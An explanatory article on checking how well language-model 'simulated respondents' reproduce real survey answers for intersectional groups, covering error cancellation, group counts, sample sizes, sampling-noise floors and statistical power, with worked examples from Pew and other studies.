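# Validating simulated human judgement for intersectional groups when there are too many groups to check

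## What does it mean to validate simulated human judgement group by group?

A simulated respondent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) that a researcher has prompted to answer questions as a person, or a group of people, with stated characteristics. Pollsters, social scientists and AI developers use simulated respondents because surveying real people takes time and money, and members of small populations are hard to find. Validation means comparing the simulated answers with real people's answers, which is the only way to establish whether the simulation is any good. Validating group by group means making that comparison for specific groups, such as older Hispanic men or Black Republican women, as well as for the general public.

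### Making a simulated respondent

To simulate a group's judgement, the researcher writes a demographic profile into the prompt, for instance a 45-year-old Black woman with a college degree who votes Republican, and adds a question with its answer options. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, used three ways to get answers from the model. In the first, the model distributes 1,000 hypothetical people who fit the profile across the options. In the second, it plays one person per request, and the researcher tallies the answers over many requests. In the third, the researcher looks up the probability the model assigns to each answer letter, without having it write an answer. All three produce a distribution of answers for the group in the profile.

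Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a more personal approach, the "digital twin", in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The prompt contains one real person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other details, and the model predicts how that person would respond.

One use of simulated human judgement is to replace survey respondents. Researchers have proposed simulating elites, small minorities and other people who are hard to reach, and running questionnaires too long for a human to complete. Simulation is most attractive for groups with the fewest available respondents. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that a single wave of a major American survey panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, whereas a model can simulate a thousand for very little money.

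The other use is to replace human raters. Companies that build AI systems pay people to say whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot replies is better, and then train or test the systems on those judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second model does the judging. An early example is *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which reports that people liked the results of AI feedback and human feedback about equally on three text-generation tasks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as substituting an AI's estimate for the probability that a human would prefer one reply to the other.

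Raters disagree partly because of their backgrounds, so developers can give the judging model a demographic profile. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, did this with 23 models and compared the models' ratings with those of real groups. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, are more optimistic about the practice than most. They asked models what share of a group would find a comment toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the pooled labels of three to five women. But in a second dataset, on the safety of chatbot conversations, the model's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific.

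### Checking the answers against real people

Validation starts with held-out human data, which are real people's answers to a survey or rating exercise that were not used to build or tune the simulation. The researcher writes profiles that match these people's characteristics and gives the model the same questions and answer options. The researcher then sorts the human and simulated answers into the same demographic groups and measures how far apart the two distributions are for each group and question. Averaging these distances over questions gives one error figure per group.

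If the errors look small enough, the researcher then applies the model to questions or populations for which no human answers exist. Hullman and colleagues call this sequence "validate-then-simulate" and object to its last step, because agreement in one setting cannot guarantee that the model is free of systematic bias in a related one. A group that nobody checked counts as a different setting, even when the questions stay the same.

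An attribute is one demographic dimension, such as age or religion, with a fixed set of values. A cell is the group defined by one value on each of several attributes, and its depth is the number of attributes used. For example, Black women are a cell of depth two, and Black Republican women are a cell of depth three. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses cells of depth two, such as Asian Hindus, and includes only those with at least 30 respondents. Amin and colleagues describe depth as a tree, in which college-educated Black women are on a branch below college-educated people in general.

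A stratum is any group for which the researcher reports a separate validation result. It can be a single cell or a much broader group, such as all adults under 30. The choice of strata limits which errors a validation can find, because errors within a stratum can cancel each other out.

### Total variation distance

Measuring "how far apart" requires a number. A common choice is total variation distance (TV): the share of one group's answers that would have to change to match another distribution. For two distributions p and q over the same options, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

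TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Rennard and Xypolopoulos give an example from a question about how much people worry about paying their bills.

| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Adults earning $100,000 or more | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Difference | −0.22 | +0.03 | +0.19 |

The differences add up to 0.44, ignoring their signs. We halve this because each person who switches counts twice, once at the option they leave and once at the option they join. The result is 0.22, so 22 in every 100 high earners would have to change their answer for the group's answers to match the country's. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

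Both rows in the table show human answers. If we replace the general public's answers with a model's simulated answers for high earners, the same calculation gives the simulation's error for that group. An error above zero does not by itself show that the model is wrong, because the human answers from a small group are only a rough sample of what its members think.

Comparing whole distributions is stricter than comparing averages. In the data of Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of the same Reddit comment on a five-point scale. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both groups averaged 0.375. But the men all chose the second or third option, while two of the women rated the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle option and one rated it very offensive. The total variation distance (TV) between the groups is 0.75. Eight raters are far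 too few to support any conclusion about men and women, but a simulation could match their shared average and still badly miss the distribution of either group's answers.

TV ignores the order of the options, so it counts a move from "very" to "somewhat" the same as a move from "very" to "not at all". Occhipinti and colleagues therefore use the earth mover's distance, which weights each move by the number of steps it covers.

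### How errors cancel

Suppose a survey asks whether people support a policy, and its sample is split equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The figures below are invented. Each entry gives the real share in favour, the simulated share, and the error in percentage points.

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 → 50 (+10) | 60 → 50 (−10) | 50 → 50 (0) |
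| White | 60 → 50 (−10) | 40 → 50 (+10) | 50 → 50 (0) |
| Both races | 50 → 50 (0) | 50 → 50 (0) | 50 → 50 (0) |

Every person in the sample belongs to a cell that the simulation gets wrong by 10 points. Yet the total is exactly right, and so are the figures for women, men, Black respondents and White respondents. A researcher who checked the overall average and then each attribute in turn would find no error.

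The model in this example answered 50% for everybody, regardless of their profiles. The same four errors could occur if all four groups really split evenly and the model predicted differences that don't exist. Reporting the four cells would help, but a larger sample would not, because the errors cancel out however many people take part.

Checking every pair of attributes can miss errors too. With three binary attributes, which make eight cells, errors can alternate in sign and cancel out in every two-attribute check. Passing the checks at one depth therefore doesn't guarantee passing them at the next, and the number of cells grows quickly with each added attribute.

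Real errors will seldom cancel perfectly, but the total can still look accurate when the error for a small group is large. If a group makes up 6% of a sample, an error of 30 points for that group shifts the total by less than two points. Partial cancellation also occurs in real ratings. When Occhipinti and colleagues added demographic profiles to the prompts of instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow instructions), the average effect on accuracy was close to zero, but the profiles had moved the models towards the judgements of some groups and away from those of others.

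The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw found the same gap in American discrimination law, and the word "intersectionality" comes from her account of it. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes a suit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim, partly because it feared that new protected classes would multiply by "permutation and combination".

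A statistical cell captures only part of what Crenshaw meant. She held that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and her argument was about how courts, feminist theory and antiracist politics treated white women and Black men as the standard cases. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) applies the phrase to models by testing whether a model's response to a pair of identities differs from what the two identities predict separately. But a cell records only how people who share two labels answered a question, and contains nothing about the institutions they deal with. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their measurements neither capture nor contradict the structural account.

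### Pew Research Center's test

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a large validation study in September 2026. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, to build digital twins of members of its American Trends Panel, a nationally representative panel of randomly selected US adults. The twins answered three survey waves that the panel members had answered between January and April 2026. The three comparisons included 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people.

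Pew Research Center supplied the twins with each person's age, race, education, party, income, county, religious attendance and past votes, among other things, and 71 more variables from an earlier survey of political values. Another model, GPT-5.1, added a short commentary on each person in the voice of a social scientist. Each twin answered one question at a time and could see its previous answers.

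In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five colleagues (2026) judged the synthetic results poor, especially for Republicans and Black adults. These results differed from the human ones by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Pew Research Center breaks the figure down as follows:

| Attribute | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.4 |
| Race or ethnicity | White 12.5, Asian 13.5, Hispanic 13.9, Black 15.1 |
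| Party, including leaners | Democratic 13.6, Republican 16.1 |
| Education | college graduate 11.9, some college 12.7, high school or less 13.6 |
| Gender | men 12.4, women 12.6 |
| Age | 18–29 13.1, 30–49 12.7, 50–64 12.7, 65 and over 12.8 |

The simulation's error is larger for each party than for the public as a whole, even though the two parties together make up most of the public. It is also larger for each of the four racial and ethnic groups. Smaller human samples are noisier, which explains some of this. But each party contains so many people that the gap between the parties and the total is more likely due to cancellation, where errors in opposite directions offset each other when groups are combined.

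The error for a whole sample can be very different from the error for a group within it. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 42% of real Hispanic adults. For everyone else, the simulation was 3 points too low, at 22% compared with 25%. If Hispanic adults make up about a sixth of the sample, the overall error is only about 7 points, despite the 55-point error for Hispanic adults. On approval of President Trump in April 2026, Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives 46% for the twins and 34% for the public. The twins were 3 points too high for Democrats and 19 points too high for Republicans, so the overall error of 12 points overstates the error for Democrats and understates it for Republicans.

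Merging answer options hides error in much the same way. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) includes a question on how well "keeps his promises" describes Trump. 53% of the twins and 38% of the public chose "very well" or "fairly well", a gap of 15 points. Across all four options, the total variation distance (TV) is nearly 0.5, largely because 40% of real adults said "not at all well", compared with only 3% of the twins.

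These figures come from one model used in one way. Pew notes that asking a model directly for a group's overall numbers generally gives more accurate results than adding up twins, but it chose twins because they allow the same breakdowns as a real survey, in any combination of attributes. The published table, however, breaks the results down by only one attribute at a time. It has rows for Black adults and for Republicans but none for Black Republicans, whose figure can't be calculated from the other two (15.1 and 16.1).

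## How many groups are there, and how many people would it take to check them all?

A typical survey wave includes about thirty Black Republicans, which is already too few for a reliable check. Each attribute a researcher adds makes the shortage worse, because it multiplies the number of groups while the number of respondents stays the same.

### Counting the groups

Crossing several attributes gives as many full cells as the product of their numbers of values. If the first attribute has k₁ values, the second has k₂, and so on up to the last, kₘ, then:

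full cells = k₁ × k₂ × … × kₘ

The researcher may also want to check broader groups, such as women, or Black women of any age. To count these too, give each attribute one extra setting, "unspecified". Black women are then the group with race and gender filled in and everything else unspecified. The total for all depths is:

groups of any depth = (k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (kₘ + 1) − 1

We subtract one because leaving every attribute unspecified describes the whole population.

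Rennard and Xypolopoulos sorted members of Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel by seven attributes: age (4 values), gender (2), race (6), income (5), party (3), religion (5) and education (6). The full cross has 4 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 21,600 cells. There are 5 × 3 × 7 × 6 × 4 × 6 × 7 − 1 = 105,839 groups of any depth. The survey waves in their study had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, which gives these averages:

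| Depth | Number of groups | People per group, smallest wave | People per group, largest wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 570 | 2,308 |
| 2 | 405 | 131 | 530 |
| 3 | 2,885 | 31 | 124 |
| 4 | 12,074 | 7 | 30 |
| 5 | 29,604 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 39,240 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 21,600 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

The averages count each person in every group they belong to. For example, there are 35 ways to choose three attributes out of seven, and each choice divides the whole sample into groups. The average group of depth three in the largest wave therefore has 35 × 10,221 ÷ 2,885 = 124 people.

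At depth seven, more than half of the cells would be empty even if every respondent in the largest wave were in a different cell.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos stopped at depth three and tested 1,355 triples. These are all the possible triples from six of the attributes, excluding education, whether or not they had enough respondents in any one wave.

These numbers depend on how finely the researcher divides each attribute, and the divisions here are coarse. Pew Research Center's question on religion has 12 answer options. Using all 12 instead of five would raise the number of full cells from 21,600 to 51,840. Adding one more yes-or-no attribute to the original seven, such as whether someone was born in the United States, would double the number of full cells to 43,200 and triple the number of groups of any depth to about 317,500.

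### How many people does one group need?

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a group supports a policy. With a simple random sample of n people from the group, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share. The margin is widest when p is one half. Setting it to 5 percentage points gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05², or about 385 people. Filling all 21,600 cells with 385 people each would take 8.3 million respondents, which is about 3% of American adults.

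Accepting a margin of 10 points lowers the requirement to 97 people per cell and 2.1 million in total. The per-cell figure is close to the minimum that pollsters use. Pew Research Center generally reports on a group only if it has the equivalent of at least 100 randomly sampled people, and publishes nothing below 50. Its typical survey of about 10,000 people includes just over 50 Muslims and 50 Hindus each, so it usually doesn't report on either group, even without crossing religion with a second attribute.

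Even with 8.3 million respondents, some cells' figures would be unreliable. A 95% margin of error fails one time in twenty, so on any one question up to about 1,080 of the 21,600 cells could be off by more than 5 points through chance alone. Because of this sampling noise in the human data, even a perfect simulation would show some error, called the noise floor.

### Why most cells are smaller than the average

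People are spread unevenly over cells. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested a medical prediction system for different groups in a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these patients, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Crossing gender, age and race or ethnicity gave 32 cells with an average of 156 patients each, but eight cells had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25.

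Attributes are also correlated, so some combinations are much rarer than they would be if the attributes were unrelated. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured this by dividing the real share of people with two attributes by the share expected if they were unrelated. The ratio was 0.14 for the rarest pairings, including Black Republicans and Republican atheists. If race and party were unrelated, a wave with thirty Black Republicans would have about two hundred.

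Weighting reduces the useful sample further. Some groups answer surveys less often than others, so pollsters count each of their members as more than one person. This corrects the balance of the sample, but it makes the results depend more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is the number of randomly sampled people who would give the same precision. A common estimate, with w as each person's weight, is:

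effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the waves that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, the actual sample size was on average 1.8 to 2.0 times the effective sample size. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) shows the same loss in a wave of 9,750 people. The full sample had a margin of error of 1.4 points, which a simple random sample of 4,900 people would match. The 835 adults aged 18 to 29 had a margin of 4.2 points, which about 545 randomly sampled people would match.

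The weights also help less inside a deep cell. Pew Research Center adjusts them to match population figures for single attributes and for some pairs, such as party by race, but not for combinations of three demographic attributes. The Black Republicans in the sample can therefore have the right total weight and still include too few women, or too few young people.

Finally, the held-out data are only part of the sample. If half of the respondents go into tuning, every cell loses about half of its people. For thirty Black Republicans, the losses add up quickly:

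| | Equivalent number of people | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty people, unweighted | 30 | ±18 points |
| After weighting, if it halves the effective sample | 15 | ±25 points |
| After setting half aside for tuning | 7 or 8 | about ±36 points |

The formula is only approximate for groups this small, but a margin of 36 points on either side would make almost any simulation look acceptable. Separate results for Black Republican men and women would each be based on about four people's worth of information.

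### What it costs to fill the rare cells

Enlarging a general survey adds few people to small groups. To double the number of Black Republicans from thirty to sixty, a pollster must double the entire sample, and nearly all the additional respondents will belong to groups that already had more people.

If a cell makes up a share s of the population, a general sample needs about 385 ÷ s people to include 385 from that cell. That is 8.3 million people for a cell of average size (one person in 21,600) and 83 million for a cell one-tenth as common. The total of 8.3 million for all cells therefore assumes strict quotas, where the pollster stops interviewing people from a cell once it has 385 of them and keeps looking for people from the unfilled cells.

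Quotas reduce the number of interviews, but the pollster still has to find people who qualify. For a survey of Jewish Americans, a group defined by one value of one attribute, Pew Research Center (2021) collected 68,398 completed questionnaires that screened people for eligibility. It interviewed 4,718 Jewish adults, about one for every 14.5 questionnaires. Because of the complex sample design and the weighting, the margin of error for these respondents was 3.0 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,070 Jewish adults.

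For a cell one-tenth as common as the average, screening the general public would take 83 million completed questionnaires. Only 12% of people invited to join the American Trends Panel answered its recruitment survey. At that rate, the pollster would have to invite nearly 700 million adults, more than twice as many as live in the United States. Some of these cells may contain fewer than 385 people nationwide.

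Pollsters can improve on random screening by returning to people whose characteristics they already know. But panels can also run short of people from rare groups. For a 2026 survey that oversampled Jewish, Muslim and Latter-day Saint adults, Pew Research Center (2026) supplemented its own panel with 2,483 people from three others. Pew also pays its panel members between $5 and $20 per survey, depending on how hard their group is to reach. Paying 8.3 million respondents at those rates would cost between $42 million and $166 million, before any spending on recruitment or interviewing.

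Recruiting rare groups can also distort the results. *Surveying Rare Populations Using a Probability-based Online Panel* (2012) identifies a strong potential for bias as well as high costs. If a pollster finds Muslim respondents through mosques, for example, the sample will have too few Muslims who never attend one. A sample can therefore misrepresent a group even when it meets its quota.

### Benchmarks that stop at one attribute

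The shortage of people has shaped how researchers test simulations. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets into a standard test of how well language models predict the answers of groups of people. The datasets yielded more than 10.9 million question-group pairs, but only five datasets, all large surveys, had enough participants for reliable results on groups defined by even one attribute, such as people aged 30 to 49. The minimum group size in these surveys was 300.

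Hu and colleagues wanted to test combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, but decided against it because each added attribute makes the groups smaller and the human answers noisier, and they had no datasets with enough participants. The averages in the table above support their decision. In the largest wave of the American Trends Panel, the average pair has more than 300 people, but the average triple has only 124. In the smallest wave, even the average pair has fewer than 300.

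The decision limits what we can learn about intersections from their results. They scored models on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. Moving from the general population to groups defined by religious practice lowered the score by 9.9 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for gender. These drops are probably larger than usual, because groups differ a lot on the questions used. But we can't tell from these scores whether devout young women are harder to simulate than devout people in general. Hu and colleagues themselves think that societal biases and model limitations often appear at intersections.

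Smaller studies can check even fewer groups. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) tests simulated survey answers against those of 1,392 people and gives separate results by gender, age and political orientation. On one measure of agreement, the full sample scores 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.89), while the smallest group, 215 conservatives, scores 0.40 (0.00 to 0.65). Crossing the three attributes would produce 18 groups averaging 77 people, so most would be much smaller than the conservative group, whose score is already this uncertain.

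*Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents on two American surveys, includes only group differences that the survey data can support. This avoids treating noise as a finding, but it leaves out many comparisons involving small or intersectional groups.

### Can the small cells be ignored?

Checking only the few hundred largest of the 21,600 cells would work if those cells held most of the population. They may not, even if each of the other cells has hardly anyone in it.

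In this example, 60% of people have the most common value of each of the same seven attributes, the remaining 40% are spread evenly over that attribute's other values, and the attributes are unrelated. These shares are invented, but they give every attribute a clear majority, which should favour the reply. The table sorts the cells by how many of the seven values are uncommon and gives the average number of people per cell in a wave of 10,221.

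| Uncommon values | Number of cells | Share of population | People per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.8% | 286 |
| One | 24 | 13.1% | 56 |
| Two | 240 | 26.1% | 11 |
| Three | 1,290 | 29.0% | 2.3 |
| Four or more | 20,045 | 29.0% | 0.15 |

The smallest cells, in the bottom row, make up 93% of all cells but hold only 29% of the population. The cells between these and the top two rows are also far too small to check. Only the 25 cells in the top two rows have more than 20 people on average, and checking only those would leave out about 84% of the population.

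Most people have an uncommon value on at least one attribute. In this example, the chance of having the majority value on all seven attributes is 0.6^7, or 2.8%. Correlation between attributes would change the numbers and could put more people in the large cells, so a researcher has to calculate the large cells' share of a real population from census or survey data.

A better reply is to check broader groups instead of dropping small ones. Everyone belongs to some group of depth two, and in the largest wave these groups have 530 people on average, so checking pairs leaves out far fewer people than checking only the largest full cells. But errors within a pair can cancel out, so broad checks are enough only if the errors in the deeper cells follow from the errors in the groups above them. If they do, a researcher can also use partial pooling, which estimates a small cell by combining its own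 few answers with a prediction from related groups. Otherwise, someone has to decide which of the thousands of cells are worth the cost of recruiting real people.

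## How much of the error seen in a small group is sampling noise?

The noise floor is the average error that a perfect simulation would have when compared with a cell's human sample. A researcher who doesn't know the noise floor can't tell whether an error in a small cell comes from the model or from sampling noise.

### Calculating the noise floor

Rennard and Xypolopoulos estimate the floor from the number of people in a cell and the way their answers divide between the options. Let pₖ be the share of the whole group that would choose option k. In a random sample of n people, the share who choose it differs from pₖ by chance, with a standard deviation of √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n). If these differences follow a normal distribution, their average size, ignoring signs, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or about 0.8 times. Halving the sum of these average differences gives the expected total variation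 distance (TV):

expected TV ≈ ½ × √(2 / (πn)) × Σ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ))

For a question with four equally popular options, each option contributes √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, and the four add up to 1.73. With 20 people, √(2/(20π)) is 0.178, so the sampling-noise floor is ½ × 0.178 × 1.73, or about 0.15. The floor falls to about 0.07 with 100 people, and halving it at any group size requires four times as many people.

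The floor also depends on how evenly answers to the question are split. If 91% of a group choose one option and 3% choose each of the others, the floor for 20 people is only about 0.07. A fixed minimum group size therefore allows much more noise on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

For weighted data, n should be the effective sample size. If weighting reduces the effective size of a sample of thirty Black Republicans to fifteen, the floor on the evenly split question is 0.18, so even a perfect simulation would appear to get 18 of every 100 answers wrong.

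### The split-half check

The formula assumes simple random sampling, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos checked it against real survey data. They randomly split every cell of at least 40 people in half and measured the TV between the halves. Both halves come from the same group, so any distance between them is sampling noise. The results were within 2% of what the formula predicts.

The split-half distance is twice the noise floor for the whole cell. Each half has half as many people, which raises the noise by a factor of √2. Comparing two noisy samples with each other, instead of one sample with the truth, raises it by another √2. The table compares the noise floor, calculated as half the split-half distance, with the error of GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model the study used most.

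| Depth | Split-half distance | Floor for the whole cell | GPT-4o-mini's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.074 | 0.269 |

The model's error is several times the noise floor at every depth, so most of it is real. But much of the increase in error with depth could be sampling noise. Error rises by 0.057 from one attribute to three while the floor rises by 0.034, and the error column includes cells of 20 to 39 people, whose floors are higher still.

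Simulated answers are noisy too. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran GPT-4o-mini four times on the same profiles and questions, the runs differed from each other by a TV of about 0.12. Collecting more simulated answers reduces this noise, but may reduce it less when simulated respondents share prompts. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) calculates that 500 independent yes/no answers would miss an even split by 1.8 percentage points on average. If the 500 simulated respondents share only 57 distinct prompts, the average miss could be 5.3 points.

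### The penalty that disappeared

Researchers had reason to expect that models would be worse at simulating people who defy stereotypes. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were 9.7% less steerable towards "incongruous" personas, whose political stance is less common in their demographic group.

In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, rare pairings had higher raw error than typical profiles, but subtracting the expected sampling noise across all profiles removed this difference and left typical profiles with very slightly higher error. The rarest pairings, such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, had the highest raw errors, but they also had the fewest human respondents and therefore the highest noise floors. The error for Republican atheists was 0.277, of which 0.099 was expected noise. The remaining 0.178 was below the average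 for typical profiles.

Subtracting the noise floor is a rough correction that can remove too much. If a simulation is 20 points too high on a yes/no question, sampling noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap to 15 points as to stretch it to 25. The average gap stays at 20, so subtracting an 8-point floor would wrongly reduce it to 12. Over-correction makes small cells look more accurate than they are, because more is subtracted from them. The true error for Republican atheists is therefore between 0.178 and 0.277.

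A second check avoids this problem. Among cells with at least 100 people, where noise matters little, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no relationship between a profile's rarity and its error. This is better evidence than the subtraction, although few cells that large contain rare pairings. The earlier finding may still hold for the statements that models write in character, which it measured instead of their distance from a small sample of survey answers.

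Correcting for noise doesn't always overturn a result. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as laughing or flirting in various situations. Differences between societies were 43% to 49% as large in the models' estimates as in a survey of more than 25,000 people. Sampling noise exaggerates the differences in the survey, but correcting for it raised these figures only to between 47% and 54%. The average society had nearly 300 respondents, far more than most intersectional cells.

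### The worst of many cells

A researcher who checks many cells will tend to look at the worst one. Suppose a simulation is perfect and the researcher tests it on 100 separate cells of 25 people, using a yes/no question on which every cell is evenly split. The standard error in each cell, meaning the typical chance deviation, is √(0.25/25), or 10 points. On average, the simulation will appear to miss by more than 20 points in four or five cells, and its largest miss will be about 27 points. With 1,000 cells, the largest miss would average about 33 points.

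*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that sampling noise also inflates common measures of how unevenly a model performs across small groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the largest deviation from the average. The measured variance between groups is too high by exactly the average sampling variance within them. In a standard income dataset, differences between groups looked statistically significant until Lum and colleagues corrected for this bias.

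One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each subgroup. *LLM GerryMandering* describes a stricter method for auditing models' answers. On artificial data with 738 subgroups and no intersectional effects, the method produced an average of 0.09 false alarms per dataset, whereas the usual 5% threshold would produce about 37. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale made every method less reliable.

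To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 cells near 5%, a researcher would have to ignore misses of less than about 35 points in a cell of 25 people, including some that may be real. If the budget allows, it is better to recruit new respondents from the cells that look worst and test those cells again, because chance error in the first sample won't affect the second.

### Reading Verasight's subgroup errors

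*Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared a June 2025 survey of 1,500 adults by Verasight with answers that OpenAI models gave in the role of the same people. Verasight is an American company that sells surveys of real people from its own online panel, so it benefits commercially if synthetic samples perform badly. On approval of President Trump, the best model's figures for the whole population were off by about 4 points per answer option, of which sampling noise would explain about one point.

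The company's accounts of the subgroup errors differ. Morris gives an average of 8 points. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) gives an average of more than 10 points. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) describes the original result as 10 points on average and up to 30 for the smallest subgroups. None of these reports states how much error sampling noise alone would produce in the subgroups.

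The 30-point figure, which was for Pacific Islanders according to the summary in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), is the least informative. Pacific Islanders make up well under 1% of Americans, so a representative sample of 1,500 might include about five. If the group were evenly split on a yes/no question, a perfect simulation would differ from the result of a five-person sample by 30 points or more over a third of the time.

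The result for Black respondents is much stronger. The model estimated their disapproval of Trump at 85%, compared with 70% in the survey. A representative sample of this size would include roughly 180 Black adults, giving a standard error of 3 to 5 points depending on the weighting, so the 15-point gap is hard to attribute to sampling noise.

Verasight's best evidence of real subgroup error comes from a later paper, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026). Morris, Leff and Enns built synthetic respondents from census records and compared their answers to 16 questions with those from about 15,000 real interviews pooled from ten surveys. This time they calculated a noise floor for the whole population by repeatedly drawing 1,000 people from the real data. The simulation's errors were about 2 points on Trump approval and congressional vote, close to the floor, but up to 12.8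 points on other questions.

Across all 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole population, 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Even if a question appeared in only one of the ten surveys, each of the three party groups would have about 500 people, and sampling noise would average less than 2 points. Almost none of the party error can therefore be sampling noise in the surveys. Noise in the simulated answers isn't the cause either, because increasing the number of synthetic respondents from 500 to 5,000 lowered the overall error by only 0.1 points.

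### When a cell passes because the test is weak

Noise can also hide a real error. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real error of a given size.

For a cell of 25 people sampled from a group that is evenly split on a yes/no question, the standard error is 10 points. A test at the usual 5% threshold therefore flags the simulation only if the measured gap between it and the sample exceeds 1.96 × 10, or 19.6 points. If the simulation is really wrong by 10 points, it will still pass about 83% of the time.

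Researchers often aim for 80% power. The smallest error that a test can detect with that power is:

smallest detectable error ≈ 2.80 × standard error

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. The table applies the rule to cells of different sizes, again for an evenly split yes/no question.

| People in the cell | Average miss of a perfect simulation | Chance of detecting a real 10-point error | Smallest error detectable with 80% power |
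|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 17% | 28 points |
| 50 | 5.6 points | 29% | 20 points |
| 100 | 4 points | 52% | 14 points |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 81% | 10 points |
| 800 | 1.4 points | over 99% | 5 points |

For thirty Black Republicans whose answers carry the weight of fifteen, the smallest detectable error is 36 points.

Asking the same people more questions helps to some extent. A researcher can average the cell's errors over a hundred questions and compare the result with the average noise floor, a far more sensitive test than using one question. But because the same thirty people answer every question, if they happen to be unusually religious or young, their answers will be unrepresentative on many questions at once, and averaging won't remove that error.

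Low power is common in medical audits. *KAISEN* (2026) tests whether the rate at which clinical risk models identify at-risk patients differs by 5 points between groups. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but none of the benchmark's 78 subgroup cells has that many. The median cell has 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, has 30.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures the effect of group size by planting the same 15-point gap in subgroups of different sizes. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs with 5 people per subgroup and 95% with 120. The paper recommends treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved, and reporting its size and the smallest gap the test could have detected. It also suggests collecting more data or pooling related groups, which can make a noisy estimate more stable.

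A validation can account for sampling noise by setting a tolerance in advance, such as 10 points, and comparing it with the 95% confidence interval for each cell's error. A cell passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise remains unresolved. With 25 people, the interval on an evenly split question extends nearly 20 points in each direction, so the cell can fail but can't pass. A cell needs about 97 people before it can pass, and at that size it passes only if the measured error is almost exactly zero.

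## When given two or three identities, do language models use them all?

A prompt that asks a model to answer as a Black Republican gives it two identities. A small error for Black Republicans doesn't show that the model used both, because the answers of an average Republican might have been close enough. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore tested the use of identities separately from accuracy. They found that simulated answers for a pair of identities mostly follow one of the two. They also found that neglecting the other currently adds very little to the error, because the models' answers for single identities are already far off.

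Their August 2026 preprint covers eight models from five organisations. The models produced about 21 million answer distributions for profiles of one, two or three attributes, using questions from 15 American Trends Panel waves from 2017 to 2021. Each wave had 67 to 128 questions with fixed answer options, on topics such as crime, religion, the economy and race. The human data used for comparison include every group with at least 20 respondents.

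### Errors as signatures

The method uses a model's errors for single identities to infer which identities it uses when given more than one. On a given question, a model may overestimate how many Black respondents choose one option and underestimate how many choose another, and show a different pattern of errors for Republicans. If the model uses both identities when it simulates Black Republicans, both patterns should appear in its errors for them. If it uses only party, its errors for Black Republicans should resemble its errors for Republicans.

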